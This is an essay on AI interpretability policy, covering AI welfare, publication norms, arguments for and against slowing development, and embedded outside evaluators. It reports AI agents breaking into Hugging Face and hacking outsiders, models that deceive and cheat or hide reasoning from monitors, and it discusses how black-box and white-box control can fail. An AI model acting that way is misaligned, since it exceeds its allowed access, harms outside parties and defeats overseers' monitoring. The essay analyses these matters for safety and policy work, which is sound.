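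Nobody knows whether any current AI system has experiences or interests, so the objection that these tools could harm the AI itself applies only if some systems do. Even a low probability of harm could matter, because developers run enormous numbers of copies of their models. If a procedure has a 1% chance of harming each of a million copies, the expected number harmed is 10,000, although the copies would probably either all have interests or all lack them.

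*Understand, align, cooperate*, an essay on AI welfare, argues that many of the best ways to protect AI systems also protect humans, so people don't have to choose between safety and welfare. It accepts that the two goals can conflict, but warns that people who focus on the conflicts may overlook measures that serve both. Understanding models is an obvious candidate for such a measure. Amodei argues that opacity makes it hard to judge whether AI systems are sentient or deserve important rights. A rule against examining them could therefore prevent people from finding out whether the rule was needed.

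Interpretability can show that a model's reports about itself are unreliable, but it can't yet show that the model is capable of being harmed. If a model says it is content but its activations strongly represent distress, that is a reason not to rely on what it says. But a model can represent a feeling without having it, just as it can represent deception without deceiving anyone, and researchers have no agreed way to tell the difference. Natural language autoencoders are unreliable evidence on this question because they often invent details and might describe feelings the model doesn't have.

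Giving up interpretability wouldn't remove most of the risk of wronging models, because developers would still train them. Ordinary training changes a model's weights without its consent, usually altering the model far more than steering does. If changing a model's aims wrongs it, doing so without understanding the result is hardly better. The risk is therefore a weak reason to stop reading models' activations, and a better reason to be careful about experiments that amplify fear or distress. Researchers could keep such experiments short and avoid them when another method would answer the question, and they would lose very little by doing so even if the models turn out to feel nothing.

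### Open, delayed or restricted publication

Most of the 2023 debate about publication concerned capabilities. Soares supported interpretability research but thought researchers should keep their work private if it could significantly advance capabilities. He wanted a network of people from different organisations who would share findings freely among themselves and promise not to use them to make AI more powerful. He admitted that secrecy would slow the research, and he didn't think the whole field should keep its work private yet, because it still needed to grow.

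One commenter thought he underestimated the harm of secrecy because he imagined that progress comes from a few big insights. Guns, cars and programming libraries became good through thousands of small improvements by the people who used them. The commenter preferred a world in which everyone could easily look inside their models, even if the tools made more capable AI arrive six months sooner.

Whether open publication is worthwhile depends on how much it speeds up interpretability research. Suppose the tools need ten more years at the present pace and dangerous AI is eight years away, so the tools will arrive two years late. Suppose also that open publication brings dangerous AI forward by six months. If it makes interpretability research 25% faster, the tools take eight years and arrive only six months late. If it makes the research only 5% faster, the tools take about nine and a half years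 and still arrive about two years late. In this example, open publication is worthwhile if it speeds up the research by a little over 5%, which seems likely in a small field.

This calculation treats all research alike, though a few discoveries probably matter far more than the rest. Hobbhahn and Chan recommended sharing findings with a high potential for capabilities among a few trusted people first, and publishing the others widely. They pointed out that nobody can reverse a publication, and that five harmless papers don't show that a major discovery will be harmless too. But dangerous findings are hard to recognise in advance. The commenter who wrote of "one tech tree" expected that researchers would often learn what an insight was good for only years after publishing it.

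Nanda opposed keeping much research secret. He told Hobbhahn and Chan that if publishing a piece of research would do harm, the researcher should usually have worked on something else. Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, agreed that it may often be better not to do such work. He added that people who do take on risky projects shouldn't be in a position to profit from them. That condition would exclude the many interpretability researchers who now work for companies that sell AI or tools for improving it.

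Delaying publication is most useful when someone can use the time. If researchers find a weakness in a model's safeguards, the model's developer can fix it before they publish, as software companies do with security flaws. Delaying publication of a general insight into how networks learn may only give a few companies a head start, unless they use it for safety.

Restricting access makes most sense for individual trained detectors. Hobbhahn and Chan warned that if researchers publish their best tests for deception, companies may train models against them. Researchers could publish how a detector works and how often it fails, while withholding the trained detector and the examples used to build it. Access to user data also needs restrictions, whether or not the research is published, since researchers can publish a method without letting anyone apply it to private conversations.

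Anthropic made its natural language autoencoders public. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released the training code, trained autoencoders for popular open models, and a website where people can try them. Within about two months, Potes Velasco's team at a university in Cali, Colombia, had used one to study how a model treats speakers of Colombian Spanish, a subject that a large American company might never have studied. The team had only the computing power available at a hackathon. A small group that wanted to infer people's nationality for worse reasons could have used the same tool with as little computing power.

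If Anthropic had kept the tool to itself, that group would have had to find another method, but so would the researchers in Cali. Keeping tools private also makes the problem of power worse, because only developers can then inspect their own models. An independent inspector with its own private detectors and secure access to the weights could reduce that problem without publishing everything. The inspector would need enough money and computing power to keep up with the companies, and someone would have to make sure it didn't misuse what it could see.

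## Whether interpretability is a reason to slow AI development or to continue

Publishing interpretability tools openly is one way to help the field catch up with AI, and slowing AI development is another. For years, mainly researchers and campaigners argued for a slowdown, but in the summer of 2026 people who build the most capable models began to argue for it publicly.

### The employees' statement

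In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

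This was a request for the ability to slow AI development and did not call for an actual slowdown, which may be why so many senior people could sign it. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Amodei, and Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and wrote that people must coordinate to slow it down in order to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

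### Amodei's change of mind

In his 2025 essay on interpretability, Amodei compared AI to a bus that people could not stop but could still steer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, he complained that legislation moved very slowly while AI advanced "at a lightning pace". According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted the government to require tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and thought more aggressive rules might become necessary later.

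By September, Amodei wanted to slow AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

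He proposed three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators, from an organisation such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its models and the way it trains them.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
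3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The essay appeared days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had left the company and accused AI developers of gambling with people's lives. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing down. OpenAI had just delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards.

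OpenAI also halted some of its work that year, announcing a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*. These pauses show that a company can stop for a week or two to fix a particular problem, but they are weak evidence that a whole industry would slow down for a year or two to improve its understanding.

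On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei later said that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, and the White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Slowing down was not the accord's theme, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

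### Five principles, but no pause

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) explains them. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a leading model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block a release or further training if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. Finally, the law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

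In 2025 Amodei wanted the law to require little more than disclosure. He later wrote that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, since a single company that did not regulate itself could endanger everyone.

Anthropic adopted a mild speed limit of its own, waiting 14 days after training a model before letting it do research aimed at making future models more capable. If each generation otherwise took 120 days to produce the next, this would slow the cycle by about a tenth. If AI shortened the work to 30 days, the wait would slow the cycle by about a third, and however short the work became, there could never be more than 26 generations a year. The real effect is smaller, because older models can keep working during the wait. Anthropic also postponed training its next model from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the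 security of its weights.

Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also says the chance of losing control of a model depends partly on how well people can see what it is doing inside, so interpretability could supply the evidence for such a change of mind. But a promise to stop is hard to rely on when the company decides what would trigger it. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, has criticised Anthropic for dropping an earlier commitment to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

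### What the extra time would buy

The simplest argument for slowing down is that interpretability research needs time. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

The argument for slowing AI development assumes that safety research continues at nearly its usual speed while capabilities slow down. Suppose that at today's pace dangerous AI is four years away and adequate interpretability tools are six years away. Halving the pace of capabilities would put dangerous AI eight years away, and the tools would arrive two years before it. But AI systems may do a growing share of interpretability research, and a slowdown would hold those systems back too. If interpretability also fell to half speed, the tools would take twelve years and arrive four years late, compared with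 two years late without a slowdown. In this example, interpretability research must keep at least three-quarters of its present speed for the tools to arrive in time. A slowdown that moved staff and computing power from capabilities to safety could easily achieve that, but one that only shut down data centres might not.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, makes a careful case for what he calls capability restraint. He thinks many opponents avoid the basic question, and that if they admit humanity might need more time to survive but still refuse to take it, their plan for that situation is "to die". He wants safety research to continue during any slowdown, and regulators to allow the next stage of development once a company can show that stage is safe enough.

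He also takes the harm from delay seriously. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that, for people alive today, even a perfectly run slowdown is worthwhile for a few years at most, because some of them will die while waiting for the benefits of safe superintelligence. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. If safe superintelligence would prevent those deaths, a year's delay has to lower the risk from AI by more than about 0.75 percentage points to be worth it for people alive today. By that standard, a first year of extra research that cuts the risk from 20% to 17% is clearly worth the wait, but a later year that cuts it from 5% to 4.5% isn't. Someone who cares mostly about humanity's survival should wait longer, since Carlsmith puts the risk of other existential catastrophes at only about 0.1% a year.

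(Bostrom uses a death rate of 2.5%, which Carlsmith thinks is too high. With that figure, even the first year is barely worthwhile.)

Carlsmith concludes that a few years of delay would probably be worthwhile. But he disagrees with people who would wait for a formal proof of safety or an extremely thorough consensus, because waiting for the last bit of certainty may do more harm than it prevents. This is a good argument against waiting for interpretability to explain everything. The argument about extra time is also incomplete, because nobody has measured how much a year of interpretability research lowers the risk. The reduction could be three percentage points or close to none.

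### The need for capable models to study

Companies often reply that they have to build advanced models to learn how to make them safe. *The Checklist*, an older plan written from inside an AI company, describes staying close to the frontier, within safety constraints, as perhaps the top priority for that stage because the company's safety work depended on access to the latest technology.

The argument for continuing has some merit, because researchers couldn't have studied unprompted evaluation awareness in a model too weak to recognise a test. Amodei says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were still too weak for this kind of research, and that studying their alignment felt like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

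But he now uses the same reasoning to argue for slowing down. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If researchers already have more to study than they can get through, a more capable model adds to the backlog. Interpretability researchers seem to be in this position. They still can't say how often their tools would find a naturally occurring hidden aim in an existing model, and they could make a lot of progress on that question without a new one.

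The argument also gives no reason for every company to race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy of competing at the frontier while trying to get rivals to copy its safety practices. He thinks this encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that the standard at Anthropic's "top" is still "woefully inadequate". He points out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees this partly works, but thinks the leader has more influence.

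### False confidence

Partial tools might also make matters worse by persuading people to go ahead. Suppose 10 of a company's next 100 models are dangerous, and a scan catches six of them and misses four. If the company trusts the scan enough to give the models work in which a failure would do three times as much damage, expected harm rises by a fifth, because four failures at triple the damage do as much harm as 12 at the original level.

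A government deciding whether to slow AI development might hear that researchers can now read a model's thoughts and conclude that the urgent problem has been solved. Investors made a similar argument in 2023, when they told governments that the problem of opaque AI had been "resolved", though they had much worse tools to cite as evidence.

Supporters of interpretability can reply that a company may put too much trust in any test, and that behavioural tests gave false confidence too. Without the scan, ten dangerous models would be in use instead of four, and the company could still trust some other test just as much. The better remedy is to stop development after a bad scan until someone has explained the result, but not to loosen restrictions on a model because its scan was clean.

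That rule is hard to keep, since a company whose tests find no problems will want credit for that. Anthropic's researchers, at least, have been frank about how unreliable their monitors still are. So false confidence is a good reason not to treat progress in interpretability as permission to speed up AI development, but not a good reason to stop interpretability research.

### Accidents that serve as warnings

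Some people worry that AI control might work well enough to prevent the small accidents that would alarm people into acting. AI control means safeguards that limit the harm an AI can do even if it is misaligned. *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* points out that society already has many ways of resisting a takeover. It argues that in most cases where controls would stop a misaligned AI, these would probably have stopped it anyway, but only after a moderately serious incident that everyone learned from. A commenter compared this to aviation, where people in the field often knew about a danger but governments acted only after passengers had died.

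The Hugging Face break-in fits the argument well. The immediate damage was limited, and many people called it a "warning shot" (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). Within two months, it helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down. But if OpenAI's existing monitor had been running, the public might never have heard of the incident.

GabrielKS argued in *The Warning Shot vs. Doom Balance Is Better for White-Box Control* (24 November 2026) that this objection "bites harder" against black-box control than against white-box control. The objection applies mainly to quick fixes that work on today's models, which pose little risk of catastrophe, but won't work on later, more dangerous ones. GabrielKS therefore compares how the risk of catastrophe, the value of warnings and the power of each kind of control change over time.

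Some invented numbers show why timing matters. Suppose today's models would cause ten minor incidents and later models ten grave ones. Black-box control prevents eight of the minor incidents but only two of the grave ones, because later models hide their reasoning better. Society is left with two minor incidents to serve as warnings, and eight disasters. White-box control is immature at first and prevents only two of the minor incidents, but it improves and prevents six of the grave ones. That leaves eight warnings and four disasters.

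The conclusion depends on white-box tools improving faster than models become harder to interpret, which nobody can guarantee. If the tools stop improving, they will prevent few accidents of either kind. Developers also can't simply choose one method over the other, because most of their monitoring today is black-box and switching it off would be reckless.

A more basic reply, which applies to both kinds of control, is that catching an AI in the middle of an attack also produces evidence that it is dangerous, without anyone getting hurt. But a company can hide a near miss more easily than an attack on another company. Amodei's proposal to make companies disclose serious incidents would help if it also covered attempts that safeguards stopped. Hugging Face's chief executive also wants mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by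 Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*.

People may not learn the right lesson from accidents. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* describes a strong personal reaction to the arrival of ChatGPT, but one that came only after years of thinking about what such a moment would mean. People without that preparation can draw very different conclusions from the same event. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly and that the agents followed a logical route to an outside server. He says commentators who panicked were repeating the industry's own story about how powerful its products are.

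If companies recorded their agents' activations, interpretability could help settle such disputes and so make warnings more useful. With today's tools, though, the evidence would be weak.

### The case against any slowdown

President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and Stanton quotes Steven Cohen of Columbia University as predicting that the administration would veto any AI rules Congress passed. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have also had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

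The best argument against any slowdown is that it would delay AI's benefits to people. Amodei himself thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. Each year of delay would leave some patients in the same position. The harm from a slowdown is therefore fairly definite, while the danger of continuing rests on forecasts and a few incidents whose meaning is still disputed.

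Careful companies would also obey a slowdown that foreign governments or secretive developers might ignore. Enforcing it would require giving someone power that could itself be dangerous. Even Hugging Face's chief executive, whose company was the victim in July, stopped short of supporting a bill that would let the government throttle or shut down an AI that had escaped control. On this view, the sensible response to weak interpretability is to spend more on improving it and fix faults as they appear, as engineers do with other technologies.

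Carlsmith shares several of these worries. He is especially concerned that international restraint would concentrate power in one country or project, or let authoritarian states catch up. He also thinks that some developers would evade the restrictions. He cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects progress to slow during a pause but still doubts that anyone could sustain one for decades.

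These objections are strong against a long pause but weaker against pacing development. Slower progress would still deliver the cures, but later, and a limit that lasts two or three years doesn't have to prevent every violation. The case against any slowdown is convincing if the danger is very small. Otherwise, the plan to fix faults as they appear depends on people surviving the first serious one.

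The argument about China is also less one-sided than it looks, because each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Carlsmith imagines two rival countries, where the chance of extinction is 50% if one builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if both hold back. Suppose the first country values a world it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at 0.5 and a shared one at 0.75. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, so the first country should wait. If the rival is going to rush, beating it is still worth 0.5, but letting it win is worth only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the first country should rush.

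The numbers depend on both governments believing in the danger. A government that thinks the risk of extinction is zero will rush whatever the other does. Clear evidence from inside a model that it was planning to deceive its developers might change such a government's mind, particularly if the government's own scientists could reproduce the finding. Amodei wants to combine cooperation on safety with export controls on chips, and he praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The controls make it harder for China to catch up, but they may also reduce trust between the two governments.

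Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reject both alarm and complacency. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they look for a middle ground between the cybersecurity community and AI safety researchers, who have mostly seen the summer's incidents as a crisis of alignment. In November they and Rishi Bommasani published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but expect the speed of its effects to depend on how fast people and organisations change. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence. If they are right, understanding a model's internals matters less than having institutions that can withstand its mistakes, and there is less need to slow AI development.

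### Who is arguing, and what they stand to gain

Many of the most prominent people in this debate work for companies that the rules would bind. Csernatoni (2026) notes in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* that AI companies keep considerable power to define the risks and the terms on which others examine them.

Anthropic shows how awkward this can become. It shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law and, critics thought, made it extremely hard for the government to block a company's AI. It also wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later backed away from this explanation. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei agreed the company could have handled both better. A month later, Amodei argued that federal law should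 mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. By then Anthropic had filed to go public, so its future shareholders also have an interest in the outcome.

None of this shows that the proposals are wrong. Amodei replied to Calvin by listing costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety, including delaying its Mythos model and supporting California's safety law when regulation was unpopular. Self-interest can also favor either slowing down or continuing. A leading company might welcome a slowdown that keeps it in front, and Amodei says that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Start-ups such as Goodfire have a simpler interest, since they sell the tools whose value is in question.

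Medical terms make these claims harder to judge. The phrase "MRI for AI" suggests a tested machine whose trained operators know how often it misses a tumour. No interpretability tool has a comparable record of detecting hidden aims. Amodei meant the phrase as a goal, but a legislator who hears that a company "scanned" its model may well assume the scan is as well tested as a medical one.

### What an embedded evaluator could ask for

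Amodei gives a good reason for bringing in outside evaluators. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him as saying "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator with an employee's access could ask for every scan the company had run, including failed scans and any it had left out of its reports.

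The evaluator could then measure how often the tools miss faults by planting some in copies of the new model, without telling the company's researchers what they were, and counting how many the researchers found. If they found 29 out of 29, the evaluator could be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than one in ten faults of that kind. To show with the same confidence that they would miss fewer than one in a hundred, they would have to find all of about 300. Some of the faults should be trained in with badly designed rewards rather than with documents that describe them, since a fault that the model has read about is probably easier to find.

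It would also help to know how many faults the white-box tools caught that the black-box monitors missed, and whether the tools flagged anything in a copy with no planted fault. The evaluator should have at least one detector of its own that the company can't access. The company should save enough data from its most capable agents for investigators to reconstruct the agents' activations after an incident.

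These tests fit best before a new model starts helping to build its successor. Anthropic's 14-day wait leaves some time for them, but it may be too short for a large set of planted faults. A better rule might end the wait when the evaluator has finished, with a minimum of 14 days.

Regulators would still have to decide what to do with the results. If they required a model to pass a scan that could reliably rule out hidden aims, no company could go ahead, because no such scan exists, and the requirement would amount to the pause that Amodei opposes. If they required companies only to run a scan, it would slow nobody down. They could instead require companies to measure and publish the share of planted faults their tools miss, and restrict each model's use according to the result. A company whose tools missed most of the faults could still study its model in a closed environment, but couldn't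 let it run research unsupervised. Improving its tools would loosen these restrictions, which would give the company a commercial reason to do the research that a slowdown is supposed to make time for.
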